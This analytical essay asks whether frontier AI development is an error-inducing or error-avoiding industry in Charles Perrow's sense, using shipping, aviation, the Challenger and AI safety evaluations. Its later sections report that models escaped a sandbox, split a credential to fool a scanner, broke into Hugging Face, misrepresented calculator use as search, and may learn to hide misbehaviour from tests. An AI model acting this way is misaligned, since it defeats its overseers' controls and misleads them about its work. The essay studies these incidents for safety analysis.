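# Is frontier AI development an error-inducing or an error-avoiding system?

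## What makes an industry error-inducing or error-avoiding

An error-inducing system is an industry whose arrangement prompts mistakes and defeats attempts to reduce them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow applied the term to marine shipping in *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999), a study of why nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships and dams fail. He contrasted shipping with commercial aviation, the standard example of an error-avoiding system. The arrangement of such an industry rewards people for finding and correcting mistakes. Ships and airliners are both expensive machines that trained professionals steer through bad weather on a timetable. Perrow thought much of the difference in their safety came from the owners, customers, insurers, unions and governments around them.

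The distinction also applies to industries Perrow never studied, including the one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. The models run in large data centres, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Cloud companies also sell access to models that others have trained. A deployer is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one. Members of the public use the models directly through chatbots or through a deployer's product, sometimes without knowing whose model it is.

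### Four sources of error at sea

In a review of shipping safety, Hetherington and colleagues (2006) list the factors that Perrow said make shipping error-inducing: the social organisation of the crew, economic pressure, the structure of the industry and its insurance, and the difficulty of regulating ships internationally.

Ships have a very authoritarian chain of command. Jonathan Wallace and Adam Briggle, in an encyclopedia entry on Perrow's book, note that first mates are much less comfortable questioning a captain than copilots are. In one case they retell, the US Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga* met the freighter *Santa Cruz II* at night. The cutter's lookouts saw three lights and correctly concluded that a ship was coming towards them on a parallel course. They said nothing to the captain because they knew he had seen it too. But the captain, who was short-sighted, saw only two lights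 and took them for a small fishing boat heading the same way as the cutter. He turned to port to pass it and steered into the freighter's path, and eleven people died in the collision.

The *Cuyahoga* had no cargo to deliver, so commercial pressure cannot explain the silence on its bridge. Deference to the captain might explain it, but the lookouts assumed that he saw what they saw, and sailors on a more democratic ship might have assumed the same. Still, most of the ship-to-ship collisions Perrow studied happened this way, with two ships on safe courses turning into each other, and he suspected the command structure. The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* finds that lapses in human performance contributed to most marine accidents, and it also singles out the traditional shipboard arrangements for command.

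Perrow found that few organisations involved in shipping had both the power and the wish to demand greater safety. In the afterword to the 1999 edition, he described the unions as weak or absent, the companies that send cargo as fragmented, and the Coast Guard as weakened. Insurance can make owners complacent where replacing a lost ship costs less than upgrading it, and an owner who dislikes one country's rules can register the ship in another.

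### The Torrey Canyon

The voyage of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* in March 1967 illustrates economic pressure. The ship was carrying about 100,000 tons of oil to British Petroleum's deep-water terminal at Angle Bay in Wales. Perrow describes its captain as experienced and meticulous. The company's agent had told him that if he missed high water at Milford Haven, at the entrance to the bay, he would have to wait five days for another suitable tide. At sea the tanker held more oil in its middle tanks than in its end ones to reduce drag. This left the hull drawing 52 feet 4 inches at its deepest point, too much for the harbour even at high water. Pumping oil from the middle tanks to the end ones would reduce this by two inches, but the captain needed about four hours in calm water to do it before the tide.

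So the captain took a short cut through the Scilly Islands, a group of 48 tiny islands off Cornwall where 257 ships were wrecked between 1679 and 1933. The normal route avoids them, but going through would save about six hours. The standard pilot book called the passage "perfectly simple" for a navigator who checked his position often, and the captain went through it at full speed. Fishing boats kept him from making his last turn when he wanted to, and six minutes later a new bearing showed him that he had overshot the channel. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard left, but the ship didn't respond because the captain had left the steering on automatic after he last used it himself. He switched it to manual and helped turn the wheel, but it was too late to clear the rocks.

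In Perrow's account, nobody ordered the captain to take a risk. The agent told him about the tide, and he could work out what a five-day delay would mean. This is production pressure, meaning commercial or political pressure to deliver sooner or cheaper at the expense of precaution. It largely explains the route and the speed. It does not explain the autopilot switch, which a captain with a week to spare could also have forgotten, and Perrow concedes that nobody knows why the captain made several of his choices. But because he had hurried, he lacked the time in which he might have noticed the mistake and recovered from it. The oil came ashore along the English Channel and caused third-party harm, meaning harm to people who did not build, buy or choose to use the system.

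### What differs in the air

Delays cost airlines money, as they do shipping companies. Wallace and Briggle report that Perrow contrasted the two industries on government regulation, pressure to meet schedules, communication between captain and crew, and the social status of the travellers. Status matters because executives, journalists and legislators fly and can complain about safety, and the whole country hears of an airliner crash within hours. The crew of a freighter that sinks in mid-ocean have little contact with politicians, and the evidence is often lost with the ship. Pilots have unions with an obvious interest in safe aircraft, and they can report their own mistakes through a confidential system supervised by NASA instead of the regulator. Perrow also concluded that ships could have used much of the technology that made flying safer, including traffic control, but did not.

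The most telling evidence about these surrounding organisations concerns accident investigation, and Perrow came to it late. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the air and at sea. Perrow had considered its marine reports, and those of the Coast Guard, an impeccable source. Then his graduate student Leo Tasca picked four collisions between ships and stationary objects, all with very heavy damage, and compared the official findings with the records of the lawsuits that followed. In each case, the official statement of probable cause neglected or ignored whatever would have made the shipowner liable, but the evidence at trial won the suit for the injured parties and the owner had to pay.

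Perrow suspected that the board's aviation wing was less prone to this bias because strong unions, airlines and regulators there monitor one another. This is conjecture, and four cases that went to court are a small and unusual sample. If he was right, the same agency behaved differently in two industries, and formal independence does not guarantee an independent finding.

Aviation has achieved its good safety record under commercial pressure. Perrow's 1999 afterword draws on the journalist William Langewiesche, who found that air traffic controllers judged themselves by how efficiently they used valuable landing slots. They had to keep landings safe, but their aim was to fit in more traffic. The record also varies widely between regions and airlines. Perrow cites figures that put Africa's accident rate at 26 times that of the United States, and in 1996 just 16 percent of the world's carriers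 accounted for 70 percent of the accidents. Older fleets and poorer airports presumably explain some of this, but they are partly the result of money and oversight. "Error-avoiding" therefore describes airlines that operate under particular institutions, since the same kinds of aircraft do worse elsewhere.

Perrow turned the contrast into a more general list in a 1994 article on *The Limits of Safety*, a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Sagan had used accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons to test Perrow's theory against high reliability theory, which holds that good organisation can make dangerous work safe. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions for this, including leaders who put safety first, redundant channels of communication and decision, and authority for the people closest to the danger. Sagan judged that the weapons record fitted Perrow's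 theory better. Perrow credited Sagan with seeing more clearly than he had how groups inside and outside an organisation use it for their own ends and so thwart its commitment to safety.

Perrow thought several conditions favour safety, including operating experience, information on errors, the closeness of elites to the system, and the density of other organisations around it. An industry's total operating experience can overstate its experience with the systems it now runs. Dick Piccard's (2011) review of *Normal Accidents* notes that the nuclear industry had 500 reactor-years of experience by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. Perrow returned to density in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), which recommends a formal scheme of error feedback that rewards contributors and, above all, a larger role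 for outsiders in accident investigations, so that many independent organisations keep those running a risky system honest. He thought secret organisations were especially vulnerable and the least likely to adopt these measures.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow is better known for a different argument, about technology. A normal accident happens when several small failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex to the degree that its parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. It is tightly coupled when it lacks the time, slack or substitutes that would stop a failure in one part from spreading.

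His model case was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two cooling pumps stopped. The emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier. A relief valve then opened as it should but stuck open, and a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had shut. According to Piccard, all four failures happened within the first thirteen seconds.

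Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. Linear interactions, the opposite of complex ones, follow the expected sequence or are at least easy to see.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, marine transport, airways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research and development firms |

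Perrow called shipping error-inducing, although he placed aircraft, but not ships, in the category where he expected normal accidents. He assigned technologies to categories by their complexity and coupling, whereas "error-inducing" describes the incentives and institutions of the people who run them. He offered his theory of normal accidents as a more basic explanation than operator error, poor training or mismanagement. His account of shipping is largely about the pressures under which owners and crews make such errors, so it is somewhat separate from that theory.

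Perrow's placement of ships is open to dispute. *TR News*, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, describes marine transportation as a large-scale system with complex interactions among its components. Perrow himself describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The designers had not meant those spaces to interact. Perrow would answer that systems differ only in degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. In Piccard's illustration, 90 percent of interactions might be linear in a system prone to normal accidents, compared with 99 percent in a safer one. If the differences are that small, a modest misjudgement could move an industry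 to another cell.

Institutions can also change how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Perrow observed that production pressure on the *Torrey Canyon* brought parts of the system closer together and reduced the slack, making the voyage more complex and tightly coupled. In air traffic control, better organisation and new equipment made the system simpler and more loosely coupled. Cases like these make it hard to treat technology and incentives as rival explanations, because the incentives changed the system's complexity and coupling.

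The distinction still matters for remedies. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought no management, however good, could remove the danger. He thought marine transport could be reasonably safe after heavy modification. Normal accidents are a small share of all accidents, even in technologies prone to them. For US nuclear plants, Piccard reports about 3,000 official event notices a year. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these were accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the accidents were normal ones, or 15 to 30 a year. In the other accidents, components failed in ways engineers had anticipated. Owners can prevent many of these by being careful, but they will not do so under the wrong pressures.

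### Six criteria

Perrow's comparison and his list of favourable conditions reduce to six criteria. An observer can check each one before any disaster happens, whereas a label based only on the accident record would not explain the accidents. The criteria have no fixed weights, and an industry may do well on some and badly on others.

1. Competitive and profit pressure exists in every industry, so the test is what caution costs the person who exercises it. For the captain of the *Torrey Canyon* the price of six prudent hours was a wait of five days.

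2. Ownership determines who can overrule the people who see a danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers objected to the launch, and managers told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision by the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm. Perrow disagreed. He saw an exercise of organisational power, and he complained that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power."

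3. The next criterion is who bears the harm. Perrow sorted victims into operators, users, bystanders and future generations. Operators can strike and users can take their custom elsewhere. Bystanders have mainly the courts, and future generations have nothing.

4. Feedback from incidents means that news of a failure reaches an organisation able to fix the cause, along with some reason to fix it. Perrow found this link broken in the American petrochemical industry, where employees of outside contractors did the riskiest work and the companies left their deaths and injuries out of the accident rates they published.

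5. Regulatory strength covers the rules themselves, the power to enforce them, and how easily a company can escape to weaker ones. After Tasca's four collisions it also has to cover whether official investigators will name the owner's part in an accident.

6. Reporting culture is the readiness of people and companies to disclose mistakes and near misses that nobody outside would otherwise learn of. When Perrow asked American chemical firms and their trade associations for help with his research, the usual reply was that they did not want to wash their dirty linen in public. Many of the chemical accidents in his book are European, because the European companies were more willing to talk.

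## The case that frontier AI development is error-inducing

Nobody appears to have published the claim that frontier AI development is an error-inducing system in Perrow's sense. Writers who apply Perrow to AI usually use his theory of complexity and coupling. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that as AI components take on larger and more complex roles, operators understand the whole system less and normal accidents become more common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) extends the theory to organisations that use AI, but adds that anyone doing so must show which parts interact. The case against the industry's incentives and institutions comes from work on related ideas, chiefly the normalization of deviance, and calling the industry error-inducing is an inference from that work.

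### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most developed argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's idea to frontier AI. They argue that AI companies may be predisposed to drift towards failure however capable their models become. A company could complete every safety process it has and still drift, because each small step can pass those same processes.

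Vaughan's main example was the *Challenger*. After earlier flights, engineers found erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and they added a heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* adds that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental. Every mission produced anomalies, so one more did not look like a warning. AI developers likewise sell products that are still experimental and often misbehave.

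Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms in AI companies, starting with production pressure. A handful of companies compete for customers while the United States competes with China. Any safety test might delay a release, and a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might block a product altogether. The burden of proof then moves to the people who want to wait, as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues support this claim with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2016 model of an AI race, a 2018 paper on race rhetoric and a 2025 paper on cooperation between laboratories. Three of the four predate ChatGPT. These sources give reasons to expect the shift, but they don't show that it happened at any launch meeting in the current race.

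False assurance from prior success is the belief that a practice is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Developers treat good scores on benchmarks (standard tests) as evidence of safety, but models have scored well while behaving in worrying ways that the benchmarks could not detect. Each generation that reaches the public without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Barkett and colleagues also mention the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence of false assurance, because it does not show whether earlier successes had made anyone careless.

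Structural secrecy means that the division of labour and the reporting hierarchy keep safety information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides it. The main evidence is the public departure of safety researchers, including Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and said it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. People who resign in protest are a self-selected group. Their complaint also fits this mechanism imperfectly, since leaders who choose products over safety may have heard the warnings. Barkett and colleagues add that red-team findings may lack the authority to change a decision, but the two papers they cite for this are about red-teaming methods.

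Proponents of this view consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the mechanism that is furthest along. Developers write their own policies on which safeguards a model needs, test the model themselves and decide whether it has passed, much as Boeing did a large part of the safety certification of its 737 MAX. Expertise also accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind every year. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them.

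"Erosion" is the wrong word, though, because Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic, and oversight that barely existed cannot have eroded much. Normalized deviance has the same problem, since it requires a norm to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues answer that in a new technology, whatever the industry does becomes the norm, so practices that a mature industry would reject become standard. That is plausible, but it describes an industry that never had adequate standards more than one that has drifted away from them. Perrow's criteria fit this case better because they do not require the industry to have been safer before.

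### What three disasters can establish

Barkett and colleagues draw the mechanisms from the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters. They chose these cases because investigators have documented them exhaustively, while organisations that have not failed rarely open their files. They accept that disasters can show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. To learn that, they would need to include organisations that came under the same pressures and stayed safe.

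They cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every sector. They take this as support, but it also makes their work harder to use for classifying AI. If deviance becomes normal even in aviation, finding it in AI companies does not show whether their industry is error-inducing or error-avoiding. The difference would have to be whether somebody notices the drift and can stop it, which makes oversight matter more than the other three mechanisms.

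Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof." The resignations and revised safety policies would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two explanations, they propose collecting successive versions of each developer's policies and comparing the dates of changes with outside events. If the companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If deviance is becoming normal, changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let a developer adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched. They leave this test to future work. It may be inconclusive, since a rival's launch can also bring new information about what a capability does in practice.

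Barkett and colleagues also admit that an engineer can inspect an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. AI developers also know much more about organisational risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same, though they concede that this claim is easier to assert than to verify.

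### A reliability engineer's standard

If AI has no mature standard of its own, one option is to borrow one from another industry. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) uses the practices of oil refining. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues against building superintelligent AI. The engineer, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes in a personal capacity.

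Refinery engineers estimate the yearly probability and consequences of each hazard. If the risk is too high, they reduce it, and if they can't, they may shut the plant down. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, about the same as an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. For a crewed spaceflight, NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew.

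The engineer finds several parts of this practice missing at frontier developers. Refineries have years of failure records and detailed causal models of their processes, while AI companies have benchmarks. Companies in mature industries write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate, and refuse to start operations that cannot meet the required confidence. They also tell decision-makers how much risk remains after all the safeguards. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a concrete estimate of this residual risk.

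These gaps are not equally good evidence about incentives. AI companies lack decades of failure records because the technology is new, but they could state how much risk they are willing to accept without such records. The engineer concedes that most companies in other industries also keep their internal estimates private, because any number would bring bad press. He or she also says that oil companies will try almost anything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning.

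The engineer's argument about hidden failures is more specific to AI. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, but a flat spare stays hidden until somebody needs it. Developers sometimes test whether a model deceives by staging a situation where it could gain from doing so. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become honest, or it may become better at recognising tests and hiding what it would otherwise do. In the second case, the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one, and the developer has lost the information it needed to fix the problem. An industry that did this routinely would be error-inducing. The engineer says that the field sometimes uses the method, but not how often.

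The engineer also compares the estimated risk from AI with the risk considered acceptable on the Manhattan Project. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave that project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in 1,000,000. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Even the lower figure is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The engineer says the comparison is rough, because the survey covers the total risk from a whole field, while a refinery assesses the annual risk of one project. The survey answers are also opinions, whereas Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk.

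### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides a broader check. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in up to six areas each, using 37 indicators that they could weigh as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table leaves out two areas, current harms and existential safety. Companies did worst in existential safety, where no grade was above D+.

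| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
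| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

Four companies' overall grades fell from the previous edition, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. Small changes may mean little, because the panel had a new member and the institute added two indicators.

The written findings are more useful than the letter grades. Almost no company obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and some developers paid their outside testers. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other developer disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

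Five companies answered the survey, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach. That objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents users from removing safeguards through further training. But Mistral also has no safety framework, which a company can publish even if it releases open models.

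The index has other weaknesses as a measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and it acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. The grades therefore partly measure openness towards the institute and agreement with a particular policy. They also do not fully corroborate the ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks.

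The grades also describe individual companies, whereas Perrow's label describes a whole industry. Anthropic scores 2.66 and xAI scores 0.65, even though they compete in the same country for many of the same customers, so their shared environment can't fully explain the grades. The best evidence for a common cause is that four developers have weakened their pledges to pause, some citing competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

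Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames incentives. In a December 2025 interview on Magzter, he said that AI companies are in a "race to the bottom" because they are completely unregulated. They are no longer completely unregulated in the United States, if they ever were. The institute's own 2026 edition lists state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Culture or power

Vaughan thought schedule pressure alone could not explain the *Challenger* disaster. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of her book, says she also blamed the scattering of knowledge among secretive silos and a culture at NASA that explained away unwelcome test results. Perrow blamed power instead of culture, relying partly on the accounts of people who had since left the organisation. He granted that the engineers had arranged their temperature data badly after the pressure to launch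 surprised them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow classed the disaster as a serious managerial failure, which he thought the people in charge could have prevented, and not as a normal accident.

The dispute matters for AI because Barkett and colleagues take Vaughan's side. Their account requires only competent people who sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe. That does not describe AI executives very well. MIRI's engineer points out that several heads of leading companies have publicly stated or implied a chance of catastrophe far above Compton's limit. They have continued anyway, some perhaps because they think a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. These executives do not believe the risk is negligible, so false assurance cannot be the whole explanation. Perrow would also consider whether anyone had the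 power to overrule them.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found few people who could halt a deployment against executives' wishes. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment that executives wanted, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. These findings concern formal authority and don't show whether any executive has overruled a safety objection.

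If Perrow is right, teaching staff to recognise drift will achieve little unless somebody outside the chain of command can stop a release. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from past disasters. It warns against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. A junior pilot may have permission to override a senior one, but that permission works only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. The paper also cites experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect when colleagues regarded the dissent as a formality.

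Kroll and colleagues reject the concern with human extinction that motivates MIRI, yet the two camps agree about incentives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rely on lessons from older industries. The technology company examples that Kroll and colleagues give also come mostly from outside frontier AI. For instance, they cite former Meta employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company ignored its own research on Instagram and teenage girls.

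### The argument on Perrow's criteria

Taken together, these works support an argument on all six criteria, but each step still needs evidence.

1. On competitive pressure, the claim is that a developer that waits loses ground to its rivals. The weakened pause pledges fit this. The argument still needs cases in which someone at a developer proposed a delay, with a record of what it cost them and whether they got it.

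2. Executives control releases and can overrule their safety staff. An advocate of this view has to show that they have done so against a specific warning.

3. The claim about harm is that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Extinction is a poor example of this, because it would kill the executives too, whereas Perrow's shipowners were insured and safely ashore. The claim depends on smaller harms and on who pays for them.

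4. Feedback fails if training hides misbehaviour or if warnings stop below the people who decide. The hidden-failure argument explains how this could happen. It needs data on how often developers train against their own tests, and on whether known faults get fixed.

5. Regulation is weak if developers set and enforce their own rules. The new state laws complicate this, and the question is whether anyone enforces them and whether companies can avoid them.

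6. Reporting culture is the least convincing part of the case. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the three leading developers earned a B- or better for sharing information, and five companies filled in a long survey from a critic. The American chemical firms that Perrow approached would hardly talk to him.

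Poor results on all six would establish only half of Perrow's definition, because an error-inducing system also defeats attempts to reduce mistakes. To establish the other half, the argument needs an example of a safeguard that somebody tried and the industry's incentives then undid. The pause pledges are the best candidate, but only if developers weakened them because of competition rather than new safety information.

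## The case that frontier AI development already avoids error

The opposite view also lacks an advocate who puts it in Perrow's terms, so the case has to be assembled from related arguments. Developers defend iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and using whatever goes wrong to improve the next release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies can manage AI as they managed electricity and the internet, by adapting as problems appear. But they only partly support the developers' position. They say that companies in many industries have raced to the bottom on safety, and that such races end once regulation makes the companies bear the cost.

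OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and thinks developers learn to make each one safe by studying the one before, according to its statement quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company regards its 2019 decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 as a product of the old view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues instead that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, iterative deployment is compatible with long delays and does not by itself justify any particular launch.

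### One correction for every user

Most people use frontier models through servers that the developer controls. The developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter, and everyone's next message goes to the corrected version. By contrast, correcting a design fault in a class of ships requires work on every ship, and each owner has to agree to pay for it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such correction. A few employees were using a new model that could work alone for long periods. In one experiment, they told it to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on the public website GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software barrier around it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model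 from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to keep the scanner from recognising it.

OpenAI withdrew access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

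This is how an error-avoiding system should work, and OpenAI did it before the public had access. But the account comes from OpenAI, which did not report how many cases the safeguards caught. Withdrawing the model could not undo what it had already done. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub post, but other people had seen it, and six record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. That did no harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back. In the month OpenAI published this account, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluations only after that, so it does not seem to have applied the earlier lesson throughout the company.

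Central control also means that a faulty new version reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them, as computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Central correction does not work for models that people download, because the developer cannot change their copies.

### What wide use reveals

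People use chatbots in more ways than a test team could invent, so faults should show up quickly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find them earlier. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. They cut old conversations off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, the team counted the same faults in real conversations.

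When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got 7 right. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming nothing would change. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the team registered these forecasts in advance. The paper adds that the forecasts used a method changed after the release, but before anyone had looked at the real rates.

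The replays also help address the worry, raised by MIRI's reliability engineer, that models learn to behave well only in tests. A model can't adjust its behaviour for a test it doesn't recognise, and GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations. However, some faults can be detected only by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a future model might omit the reasoning that reveals them.

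Developers can find a fault and still not remove it. The only new kind of misbehaviour the team found was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. Two releases later, GPT-5.4 still did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, 21 times the rate the team had forecast.

### Who suffers from the errors

AI developers meet Perrow's condition that elites be close to the system, because they work with their own models. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI's employees also use their company's coding agents. In one of the replays at OpenAI, the long-running model issued a command to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. An engineer who lost work to such a command could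 complain to the colleagues who trained the model.

But employees mostly notice the faults that affect software engineering. They are less likely to suffer when a model gives bad advice to a teenager or favours some job applicants over others. A company that depends on a model for most of its code will also find it harder to switch that model off.

Customers are supposed to act as a check on some of the remaining faults, because they can leave for a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for this comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only a few companies, and a regulator,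 not customers, took away Cruise's licence.

They contrast self-driving cars with social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms and the market did not correct them. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still dispute what the feeds do to people. Frontier models cause both traceable and hard-to-trace harms. A programmer whose coding agent deletes a database knows which product to blame, while someone flattered by a chatbot into a bad decision may never notice, and so has no reason to switch.

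### Faults in print

With most major releases, the leading developers publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what they found wrong with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's public change log records a correction to misconfigured health tests and a caveat, which OpenAI added six days after the release, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. In one card, Anthropic covered complaints from pilot users, monitoring of its own staff's use and a review of training data. It has tested OpenAI's models alongside its own and published the worrying behaviour it found in all of them. Perrow could get little information of this kind from American chemical companies.

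The cards also let readers check whether known faults become rarer from one model to the next. Much of their content concerns misalignment, behaviour that goes against the developer's or user's intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic report mixed results. Anthropic's greatest improvement came with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of that model's card.

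| Newer model | Compared with | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Similar rates in many of 20 categories | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | More misaligned in most categories, in simulated coding work | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | More inclined to go beyond what the user wanted, though rarely | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | About half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI |
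| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Similar overall rate, with some increases | Anthropic |
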